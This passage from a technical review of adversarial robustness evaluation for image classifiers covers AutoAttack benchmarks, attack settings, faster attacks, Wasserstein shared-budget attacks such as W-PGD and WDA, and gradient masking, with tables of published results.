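| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

AutoAttack skips the remaining attacks once one has fooled an image, so robust networks take longer to test than weak ones.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Accuracy under AutoAttack can therefore be lower than accuracy under any single attack, since different attacks may fool different images. The next table gives five of Croce and Hein's results, in percent. Besides PGD-AT and TRADES, it includes defences from Atzmon et al. (2019) and Xiao et al. (2020).

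| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| PGD-AT, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

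Three of the four attacks give nearly the same results on PGD-AT and TRADES, while Square Attack is weaker. On the other two CIFAR-10 networks, relying on any one attack could have been badly misleading. FAB failed on every image that Xiao's network had labelled correctly, while Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 20.44%.

Square Attack was also the strongest or joint-strongest component on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. An MNIST evaluation that uses only gradient-based attacks, as many early ones did, may therefore overstate robustness even for a sound defence.

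Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from recently published papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts.

### Settings that change the result

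*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured how much the settings matter for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The table shows its accuracy under variants of PGD, all with a budget of 8/255:

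| Loss | 20 steps of 0.003 | 10 steps of 2/255 | 20 steps of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 51.14% | 50.54% | 49.36% |
| Margin, untargeted | 49.95% | 49.38% | 48.48% |
| Margin, each of 9 targets | 47.81% | 47.28% | 46.43% |

The weakest variant left 4.7 points more accuracy than the strongest, although the network was the same.

**The number of steps and the step size** should be chosen together so that their product is well above 2ε. A pixel that starts at one end of its permitted range may need to travel 2ε, or 16/255, to reach the other end. Twenty steps of 0.003 cover only about 15.3/255, while 20 steps of 2/255 cover 40/255. If the steps are very large, however, the attack can keep jumping over a narrow peak in the loss.

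Restarts help when an attack's success depends on its starting point. If a random start succeeds on an image 30% of the time, five independent starts will all fail about 17% of the time, and 20 will all fail less than 0.1% of the time. The evaluator should count the attack as successful on an image if any start succeeds. Averaging the accuracies from separate runs gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy.

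**Targets** matter because an untargeted attack can push toward one wrong label when another would be easier to reach. The margin loss, for example, always pushes toward the wrong label with the highest current score. In the table, trying all nine wrong labels lowered accuracy by about two points, but took nine times the compute on images that were never misclassified. Croce and Hein found much larger differences on some networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and five restarts, and 35.93% under the targeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually slightly stronger.

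The choice of loss matters less under L2, the norm in which WRM trains. On five CIFAR-10 networks tested at an L2 budget of 0.5, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was within 1.8 points of the full AutoAttack result.

### Showing that an attack has converged

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack has converged, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits their recommendations with prompting AutoAttack. The basic method is to repeat the attack with, say, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps and plot the average loss and the accuracy. The attack has levelled off once doubling the steps changes the result for only a handful of images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) includes such a plot for PGD at 4/255, in which loss and accuracy both settle smoothly.

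Accuracy under PGD should not rise as the number of steps grows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this as a check, because 100 steps of PGD should be a stronger attack than 20. If accuracy does rise, the code may be returning the last point it visited instead of the best one.

A flat curve shows only that this attack, with these settings, has stopped improving. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached. A convincing check therefore also varies the step size, the loss and the number of restarts. Reporting how many additional images the last restart fooled is useful too. If the tenth restart still fools 50 new images out of 10,000, more restarts will probably lower the accuracy further.

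### Faster and stronger attacks since AutoAttack

AutoAttack is too slow to run after every training epoch. Gao and colleagues' minimum-margin attack saves time by using the plain margin z_t − z_y as its loss, with Auto-PGD's step-size rule. It tries only the wrong labels with the highest scores on the clean image, one at a time, and stops as soon as it succeeds. MM3 tries three labels with 20 steps each, MM5 tries five, and MM+ tries nine with 100 steps each. The table gives accuracy under attack and running time on one graphics card for ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD-AT. For AutoAttack, the table uses the targeted version that Croce and Hein recommend.

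| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 26.45% | 60 s | 57.68% | 166 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s | 49.15% | 332 s |
| MM5 | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s | 48.69% | 587 s |
| MM+ | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s | 47.29% | 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s | 47.36% | 25,116 s |

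MM3 comes within 0.6 points of AutoAttack on both CIFAR datasets in 2 to 3% of AutoAttack's time, so it is well suited to choosing checkpoints. On SVHN it is 1.8 points off, which is too much for a final result. MM+ matches AutoAttack on all three datasets in about a quarter of the time or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, whose 51.14% on CIFAR-10 is the same as in the test with steps of 0.003. Larger steps would have lowered it to 49.36% with no extra computation.

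Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the loss p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong label and p_y is the probability of the correct one. They tested 29 leading RobustBench networks. On every network, accuracy under their single attack was within 0.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and the attack took 3% of the time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD brought accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all the networks, in a quarter of the time.

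Xie and colleagues also estimated how much AutoAttack misses by combining 17 attacks against the top ten CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack for nine of the networks, and 0.99 points lower for the tenth, which mixes the outputs of different networks. PGD with 100 steps and cross-entropy left accuracy two to three points higher than AutoAttack did on the same nine networks, and 6.9 points higher on the tenth. AutoAttack is therefore precise enough to test the gain of about two points reported for UDR, but PGD alone is not.

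AutoAttack can miss errors because it targets only the nine labels with the highest scores. A label with a lower score may be easier to reach if its score rises faster. Suppose label A trails the true label by 1 point and gains on it by 2 points per unit of distance, while label B trails by 3 and gains 10. A takes the lead after 0.5 units and B after only 0.3. Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, ranks labels by this distance, which is the gap divided by the rate of gain. By targeting the labels with the 18th- and 52nd-highest scores, it found errors on ImageNet that AutoAttack had missed. Such cases are rare. Over nine networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy under MALT was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and MALT ran 3.4 to 5.2 times as fast.

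Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality score covers all budgets at once. It uses the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, which is smaller for stronger attacks:

optimality = (box − area for this attack) / (box − area for the best attack)

The "best attack" takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. The box is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which this combined attack reaches zero accuracy. If the box is 0.9, the best area is 0.3 and an attack's own area is 0.36, that attack's optimality is (0.9 − 0.36)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 90%. The next table gives L∞ scores averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks. The running times are useful only for comparing the attacks with each other.

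| Attack | Optimality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.9% | 8 s |
| C&W | 62.5% | 2,314 s |
| Iterated FGSM | 94.6% | 692 s |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 712 s |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | 626 s |

The L∞ version of C&W did no better than FGSM and took almost 300 times as long, so it adds little to an L∞ evaluation. Under L2, Auto-PGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, which adjusts the perturbation's size separately from its direction. DDN took 278 seconds, compared with 709 for Auto-PGD, so it is a good additional test for networks trained with WRM. It also returns a distance for each image, which helps estimate the effect of a shared budget.

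The same attack can perform very differently in different libraries. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% under L∞ in the AdvLib library but 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noted that AdvLib uses DLR by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. They also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A report should therefore name the library, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

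### The accepted minimum in 2026

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, and it still has that role in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for instance, describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Evaluators usually run the version with targeted DLR and targeted FAB on the full test set at the customary ε. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, the larger "plus" version raised the attack's success rate by only 0.08% and took more than five times as long. For most networks, an evaluator would gain more by using that time to run a different attack.

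Some papers save time by weakening AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used fewer images, left out FAB, and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. A paper that reports a score from a weakened version as an AutoAttack score should list the changes.

Even at full strength, AutoAttack cannot adapt to unusual components in a classifier, which is why an attack adapted to MeanSparse did better against that filter. This matters less for WRM and UDR, which change only the training and leave an ordinary network to attack. Classifiers with random outputs need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's version averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB, whose solutions lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them.

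AutoAttack is also too strong to rank networks with little robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so its evaluation used weaker attacks. A weakly penalised WRM network could also fall that low at 8/255, in which case smaller budgets would be more informative.

AutoAttack's main limit for distributionally robust training is that it tests only the pointwise threat model. It does not search for the best way to divide a shared budget among the images.

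## Attacking with a budget shared across the test set

AutoAttack and the other standard attacks give every image the same limit ε. WRM and Wasserstein fine-tuning train against an adversary that can move one image further than ε if it moves others less, which these attacks cannot do. The accuracy measured with a fixed limit is still an upper bound on accuracy under a shared budget, but a loose one. An attack at 8/255 fails on an image whose nearest misclassified point is 9/255 away, and it usually moves an image by the full 8/255 even when 2/255 would be enough.

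A shared-budget attack must also set how far to move each image. W-PGD bases this on how steeply each image's loss rises, while WDA bases it on the distance to the nearest error it can find.

### Steps that depend on the gradient

Bai and colleagues derived their 2023 attacks from the rate at which the worst-case average loss rises as the budget opens up from zero. Suppose an attack moves image i by a small distance r_i in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and let a_i be the rise in loss per unit of distance. If distances are in L∞, a_i is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. In L2, it is the length of the gradient. The average loss then rises by about the average of r_i·a_i, while a W_p budget requires the average of r_i^p to be at most ε^p. Hölder's inequality limits the gain:

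average of r_i·a_i ≤ (average of r_i^p)^(1/p) · (average of a_i^q)^(1/q) ≤ εΥ

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and Υ = (average of a_i^q)^(1/q). The gain reaches this limit when

r_i = ε · (a_i/Υ)^(q−1)

Under W2, q is 2, so each image moves in proportion to its steepness. Under W∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every image moves by ε, as in ordinary FGSM. The table applies the rule with ε = 8/255 to the two images from the discussion of fine-tuning, whose slopes sum to 1 and 7.

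| Budget | q | Flatter image moves | Steeper image moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| W2 | 2 | 1.6/255 | 11.2/255 |
| W1.5 | 3 | 0.26/255 | 12.7/255 |

As p falls towards 1, almost the whole budget goes to the steeper image. In a test set of 10,000 images, the rule would push the steepest one far beyond the range where its slope predicts its loss well. The step formula therefore needs p > 1, and Bai and colleagues ran their attacks under W2.

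W-FGSM makes this move once. W-PGD repeats it in smaller steps of size α:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · h(g_t) · (a_t/Υ)^(q−1) )

Here g_t is the image's current gradient and a_t is its steepness. The direction h(g_t) is the sign of the gradient for L∞ distances and the gradient divided by its length for L2. Because Υ is an average over the test set, the attack needs the gradients of all the images to set the scale of each step.

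The projection Π also acts on the whole set. If the W_p distance D exceeds ε, Π multiplies every image's displacement by ε/D. Suppose two images have moved by 6/255 and 12/255 under a W2 budget of 8/255. Their root mean square displacement is about 9.5/255, so the projection shrinks the displacements to about 5.1/255 and 10.1/255. If the first image had crossed the decision boundary at 5.5/255, the network classifies it correctly again, and the attack has to move it across the boundary a second time.

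Calculating D exactly would require finding the matching between original and altered images with the smallest overall distance. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they paired each image with its own altered version. This pairing can only overstate the distance, so the attack never exceeds its budget. It is exact if every altered image is closer to its own original than to any other original with the same label, which is likely for small changes to photographs.

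### A loss that goes flat after an error

The choice of loss matters much more here than in a pointwise attack, because the steepness of the loss at each image determines how far that image moves. With two labels, the size of the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the true label leads. Suppose the network classifies one image correctly with m = 3 and another incorrectly with m = −3, and the margin is equally steep at both. The gradient is e³ ≈ 20 times as large at the misclassified image. Under W2, W-FGSM would move that image 20 times as far and use over 99% of the squared budget on an image the network already gets wrong.

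DLR has a similar fault. If the true label has dropped out of the top three, the loss is the gap between the highest score and the true label's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 4.9 and 4.8 for three wrong labels and 0 for the true label give a loss of 5/0.2 = 25. An attack can keep raising the loss by drawing the top three scores together, without causing any new errors.

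ReDLR, the rectified version of DLR, is flat once an image is misclassified. That image then no longer contributes to Υ, which leaves longer steps for the images the network still gets right. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the leading RobustBench networks kept an average of 75.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. The W2 version of PGD left 74.62% with cross-entropy, 78.69% with DLR and 61.69% with ReDLR. Cross-entropy did slightly better than AutoAttack here, unlike in L∞, but ReDLR was by far the most effective loss in both norms.

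W-PGD can reveal differences between networks that have similar accuracy under pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues tested two WideResNet-70-16 networks, one trained with 100 million generated images and the other with extra real ones. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their accuracy was 66.11% and 66.58%, respectively. Under W-PGD with a W2 budget of the same size, it was 59.34% and 47.97%. Some of this 11-point gap could reflect how well the attack works on each network, since both W-PGD figures are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

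The sensitivity Υ also gives a quick estimate from the other side. Let L_wrong and L_right be the average losses on images the network gets wrong and right. If each new error adds about L_wrong − L_right to the total loss, an attack that raises the average loss by εΥ can lower accuracy by at most about

εΥ / (L_wrong − L_right)

With losses of 2.4 and 0.4 and εΥ = 0.3, accuracy falls by at most 15 points. On a ResNet-18, running the one-step attack and computing this bound took 0.49 seconds per 100 images, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But the bound holds only as ε approaches 0, and it assumes that small attacks rarely succeed. At the usual budget of 8/255, Bai and colleagues found networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack was below the supposed lower bound, so the bound does not certify accuracy at that budget.

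### Finding errors first and paying for them afterwards

W-PGD wastes budget even with ReDLR. Some images move farther past the decision boundary than they need to, and others use up distance but stop just short of it. Le and colleagues' Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) avoids both problems by searching for errors and allocating the budget in separate steps.

Their own search treats each correctly classified image as follows:

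1. It picks the wrong labels with the highest scores: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet.
2. For each label, it walks away from the image in steps of ε/4, always in the direction that most raises that label's score relative to the true label's. It takes up to 16 steps, with no projection.
3. When it first reaches a misclassified point, it bisects the last step. It tests the midpoint between the last correct point and the first wrong one, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats this eight times.
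4. It keeps the nearest error found for any of the labels.

At ε = 8/255, each step is 2/255 long, and eight bisections of a step locate the crossing to within 0.01/255. WDA can also use points from any other attack. Le and colleagues ran the other attacks at both ε and 4ε, then used 12 bisections on the straight line from the original image to each misclassified point.

The allocation stage is a linear program. Each image has a list of candidate points, which always includes the original at distance 0. Let w_ik be the probability that the attack moves from image i to its candidate k, d_ik the distance between them, and e_ik equal to 1 if the network gets the candidate wrong and 0 otherwise. For N equally weighted images, the program is to maximise

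sum of w_ik · e_ik

subject to w_ik ≥ 0, a total of 1/N for each image, and sum of w_ik · d_ik^p ≤ ε^p

If each image has one known error, the solution is the greedy rule from the five-image example, which moves images to their errors, nearest first, until the budget runs out. Under W∞, the program counts every image with a known error within ε.

The next table shows the difference on four invented images. Distances are in units of 1/255, so a W2 budget of 8/255 allows a total squared distance of 4 × 8² = 256.

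| Moved by W-PGD | Nearest error found | Fooled by W-PGD | Share fooled by WDA | Squared distance spent by WDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | yes | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | no | 1 | 49 |
| 9 | 6 | yes | 1 | 36 |
| 11 | 14 | no | 0.83 | 162 |

W-PGD uses 254 units and leaves 50% accuracy. WDA frees the distance that the first and third images did not need and all the distance W-PGD used on the other two, and it leaves about 4% accuracy. Every distribution WDA returns stays within the budget, so the model's accuracy on it is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. The tightness of this bound depends entirely on the errors the search has found.

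### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues measured a ResNet-18's accuracy under three threat models, and the results show how much the method of attack matters. The model's clean accuracy is 84.59%, and all the attacks in the table use an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | pointwise | 55.54% | 104 min |
| W-PGD, used directly | W2 | 46.71% | 5 min |
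| WDA on AutoAttack's points | W2 | 34.96% | 104 min |
| WDA on minimum-margin points | W2 | 32.74% | 2 min |
| WDA on W-PGD's points | W2 | 31.42% | 5 min |
| WDA with its own search | W2 | 25.19% | 4 min |

The W-PGD figure is reproducible, since Bai and colleagues had already obtained 46.58% for the same network. But it is 21.5 points above the accuracy under the strongest known attack. Pointwise attacks on this network differed by only about three points, so measurements under a shared budget are much less settled than pointwise ones. Bai and colleagues reported gains of at most 9.66 points for Wasserstein fine-tuning under W-PGD, which is less than the amount by which W-PGD can overestimate accuracy.

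Reallocating the budget accounts for only part of the drop from 46.71% to 31.42%, because WDA could also use W-PGD's points from the larger budget of 4ε and the bisected errors. Le and colleagues tested bisection separately. Across four attacks and three datasets, it lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points under W1 and W2. Under W∞ it made almost no difference to three of the attacks, since a pointwise attacker gains nothing from reaching an error with a smaller perturbation.

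Le and colleagues ran the same comparison on 18 networks from RobustBench. The table gives averages for each dataset.

| Dataset | Networks | Budget | W-PGD directly, W2 | WDA on W-PGD's points, W2 | WDA, own search, W2 | WDA, own search, W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 45.56% | 33.63% | 29.52% | 17.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 23.24% | 14.21% | 9.08% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 35.10% | 25.06% | 17.71% | 8.84% |

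Over all 18 networks, the W2 averages are 38.3% for W-PGD used directly, 27.4% for WDA on W-PGD's points and 22.4% for WDA with its own search. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had no adversarial training and scored 0% throughout. Excluding that network raises the CIFAR-10 average under W2 for WDA with its own search to 32.8%.

WDA's own search gave the lowest or tied-lowest accuracy under W2 on every network, but it was not always best under W1. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, W1 accuracy was 2.03% with WDA's own search and 0.00% when WDA used W-PGD's points. This is probably because the search takes 16 steps of ε/4, so it can move an image at most 4ε. If it finds no error within that range, WDA cannot make the network misclassify the image, however much of the budget remains.

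The search can also miss errors close to the image, which can change the ranking of two networks. A WideResNet-28-10 kept 65.84% accuracy under the strongest pointwise attack that Le and colleagues ran on it, five points less than a larger WideResNet-70-16. Under W2, WDA's own search reversed the order, with 40.76% for the smaller network and 38.32% for the larger one. When Le and colleagues counted only errors within ε, the same search left the smaller network with 72.13% accuracy. Compared with the pointwise attack, it had therefore missed errors on at least 6% of the images. On the larger network the shortfall was only 2.5 points. With the points found by W-PGD, the larger network was ahead under W2 as well, by 42.80% to 41.55%.

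An evaluator can guard against this by putting the points from all the attacks into one linear program. Extra points cannot raise the measured accuracy, and for each image the program selects the error that uses the least of the budget, whichever attack found it.

### When cross-entropy ranks networks in the wrong order

WDA counts errors in its allocation stage, whereas the training methods minimise a worst-case surrogate loss. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about how this difference affects comparisons between classifiers. Both hold for every p from 1 to ∞.

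One theorem identifies the losses that rank classifiers by their worst-case error rate for every data set and radius. Such a loss must equal the error (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one) times a fixed positive number, plus a constant for each label. The constants don't affect the ranking because the adversary cannot change labels, so they add the same amount to every classifier's loss. Cross-entropy fails this condition because its value on a correct prediction depends on the classifier's confidence. A classifier that is confidently right on most images and wrong on a few can therefore have a lower average loss than one that is hesitantly right on all of them.

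The other theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. Its proof for finite p uses a data set with a single image. In an example with ten labels and a W2 budget of 8/255, classifier A is right everywhere, with a cross-entropy of 0.01, except at one point 8.43/255 from the image, where it is wrong with a cross-entropy of 0.70. The adversary can move 90% of the image's probability there, since 0.9 × 8.43² ≈ 64 = 8². A's worst-case error is then 90%, and its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.70 ≈ 0.63. Classifier B is right everywhere but barely, with a cross-entropy of 2.00. Training that minimises the worst-case loss would therefore select A, even though B's worst-case error is zero. The same argument covers DLR, the plain margin and the hinge loss.

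Neither theorem shows that cross-entropy usually misranks real networks, and the evidence from trained networks is limited. Le and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks. They identify one that, on the full test set, kept more accuracy under WDA than the ResNet-18 but had a higher worst-case cross-entropy. Their larger reversals, in which one network has 0% error and the other 100%, each use a single hand-picked image as the entire data set.

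### Other attacks called distributional

Despite its name, the attack in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) gives each image its own budget. Every altered image must stay within ε of the original in L∞, so one image cannot use another's allowance. The attack treats the altered test set as a distribution and moves it towards higher loss. Each step adds to an image's own gradient a term that depends on all the other images, and part of this term pushes similar altered images apart.

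Each image has its own pointwise maximum, so linking the images cannot raise it and can only help the search get closer to it. Linking did help at the time. On a PGD-AT network for MNIST, a single run of the linked attack at ε = 0.3 left about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With random restarts, the linked attack took first place on the public white-box leaderboards run by MadryLab, the group that introduced PGD-AT, leaving 88.79% accuracy on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10.

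*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses a Wasserstein ball in yet another sense. Its adversary moves brightness between the pixels of one image, and the distance measures how much brightness moves and how far. Each image has its own ball, so this too is a pointwise threat model.

The Partial Sinkhorn attack borrows techniques from that method but, unlike it, shares its budget across the test set. In *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) limit the average L1 distance over the test set, where L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They identify the same problem that led to ReDLR, which is that the gradients of a logistic loss direct the budget towards images that are already misclassified. They keep the loss unchanged and add an entropy penalty on the transport plan, a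 table of how much brightness goes from each pixel to every other. With this penalty, points near the decision boundary in their two-dimensional example move just across it instead of to the edge of the permitted region.

The algorithm replaces the loss with a linear approximation, solves the penalised problem by repeatedly rescaling the plan, and then updates the approximation. The rescaling is partial because it forces the plan to match the original image but leaves the altered image free. Bertolace and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges, it converges to a stationary point of the penalised problem, provided the loss is convex in the image. That condition holds for linear classifiers with a logistic loss but generally fails for deep networks.

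Their tests on real images use linear classifiers that separate pairs of MNIST digits, 0 from 1 and 3 from 8, and compare Partial Sinkhorn only with FGSM. Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more for the same average L1 change, especially when the change was small. However, the comparison favours Partial Sinkhorn for a reason unrelated to sharing the budget. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which is the best use of an L∞ budget on a linear classifier but a poor use of an L1 budget. A pointwise L1 attack would be a better control. Partial Sinkhorn is also hard to scale, since the transport plan for one MNIST image has 784² ≈ 615,000 entries and the plan for a CIFAR-10 image would have over nine million. For deep networks, W-PGD and WDA are the practical choices.

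### Does a shared budget describe a real attacker?

A shared budget suits an attacker who alters many images and cares about the overall result. For example, someone uploading thousands of altered pictures past a content filter might want as many as possible to get through while keeping the average loss of quality low. They would make small changes to the pictures that are easy to disguise and larger changes to a few of the rest. Testing with the same fixed limit for every image would underestimate how many get through.

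Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the exact data distribution, but the best allocation requires much less knowledge. It fools the network on every image whose nearest error lies within some cut-off distance and leaves the other images alone, apart from at most one that it splits. An attacker who has estimated the cut-off from similar images can apply it to each new image as it arrives.

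The main objection to a shared budget is that harm and detection often depend on single images. Someone who alters one road sign gains nothing from leaving other signs untouched, and a person checking that sign sees only the change made to it. A limit on each image models this attacker better, because an average limit would permit changes that anyone would notice, such as turning a small share of the images completely grey.

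That objection is weaker against the WDA results than against the threat model itself, because WDA's search never goes beyond 4ε. The 25.19% for the ResNet-18 was therefore measured against an attacker limited to a root mean square distance of 8/255 and a maximum of 32/255 for any image. The maximum is a side effect of the search settings, but an evaluator could impose one deliberately by deleting all candidates beyond a chosen distance before solving the linear program.

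Bai and colleagues also defend the shared budget without reference to an attacker. A test set is only a sample, and the images a network later has to classify will follow a somewhat different distribution. If that distribution lies within the Wasserstein ball, accuracy on it cannot be lower than the worst case over the ball. The radius is hard to choose, however. The general bound they use for the expected distance between a sample of N images and the full population shrinks like N^(−1/n), where n is the number of pixel values. With n = 3,072, doubling the sample lowers the bound by about 0.02%. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the bound is probably very pessimistic, and Bai and colleagues cite a result that avoids the dependence on n under further assumptions. Still, the argument doesn't show that 8/255 is the right radius, and new photographs aren't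 chosen to cause errors, as an attacker's images are.

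## How gradient masking inflates accuracy under attack

Gradient masking raises accuracy under attack without making a network more robust. Some defences cause it by design, but it can also develop during ordinary training.

### Defences that obfuscate their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", its term for gradient masking caused by how a defence is built.

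Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence includes a step with no useful slope or the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real encoding on the forward pass and use a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

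Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws.

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in sequence, for instance to clean up an image before classifying it. The chain acts like one extremely deep network, and gradients grow or shrink as they pass through it until they are useless. The attacker can again approximate the cleaning step on the backward pass, or search over other variables whose gradients don't explode or vanish.

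Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table gives an example of each kind, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 for the new attacks.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
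|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | exploding or vanishing | 46% | 9% |

PGD-AT without any encoding kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscates gradients. Thermometer encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, though it seemed to add more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

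WRM appeared at the same conference, but the study excluded it and one other defence because both claimed provable security. The seven-out-of-nine figure is therefore not evidence for or against WRM. No attack can break a valid certificate, but WRM's accuracy at budgets larger than the certificate covers is still measured with gradient-based attacks.

### Masking in an ordinary network

WRM, UDR and Wasserstein fine-tuning all produce an ordinary network, with no encoding step, random component or loop that cleans the input. Any gradient masking must therefore come from the shape of the loss around the images, sometimes made worse by rounding.

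One possible cause is saturation, in which a near-certain prediction leaves cross-entropy almost flat even if the decision boundary is near.

Strong curvature in the loss can also mask gradients. Suppose the loss along some direction peaks 3/255 from the original image, dips, and then climbs until the model misclassifies the image at 7/255. PGD with steps of 2/255 moves to 2/255 and then to 4/255, where the slope has the opposite sign, so it steps back to 2/255. It keeps alternating between these two points, so extra steps do not help it reach the error.

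The loss can also be nearly flat at the original image and then rise sharply a short distance away. By contrast, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes the loss in an undefended network as rising quickly along the gradient and staying high.

A small gradient alone does not stop a pointwise attack such as PGD, which ignores the gradient's size. Dividing every gradient by a million changes nothing unless rounding interferes. Small gradients can weaken W-PGD, however, because it uses gradient size to divide the budget among images. In the earlier two-image example, the one-step version moves the flatter image by only 1.6/255. If that image's loss rises sharply 2/255 away, the attack stops short of the rise, whereas ordinary FGSM would go past it. This is a particular concern for WRM, because its penalty favors small gradients at the training images.

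The attacker's loss can also pull the attack in a poor direction when one of its terms has a much steeper gradient than the others, a problem *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes as imbalanced gradients.

### Saturated outputs and rounding

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number changes neither its predictions nor its robust accuracy, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient disappear. The earlier formula for that gradient weights the slope of the true label's score by p_y − 1 and the slope of each wrong label's score by p_i. The table shows these weights in single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use, for a network with three labels and scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first label is correct.

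| Scores multiplied by | Weight of true label | Weight of second label | Weight of third label | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

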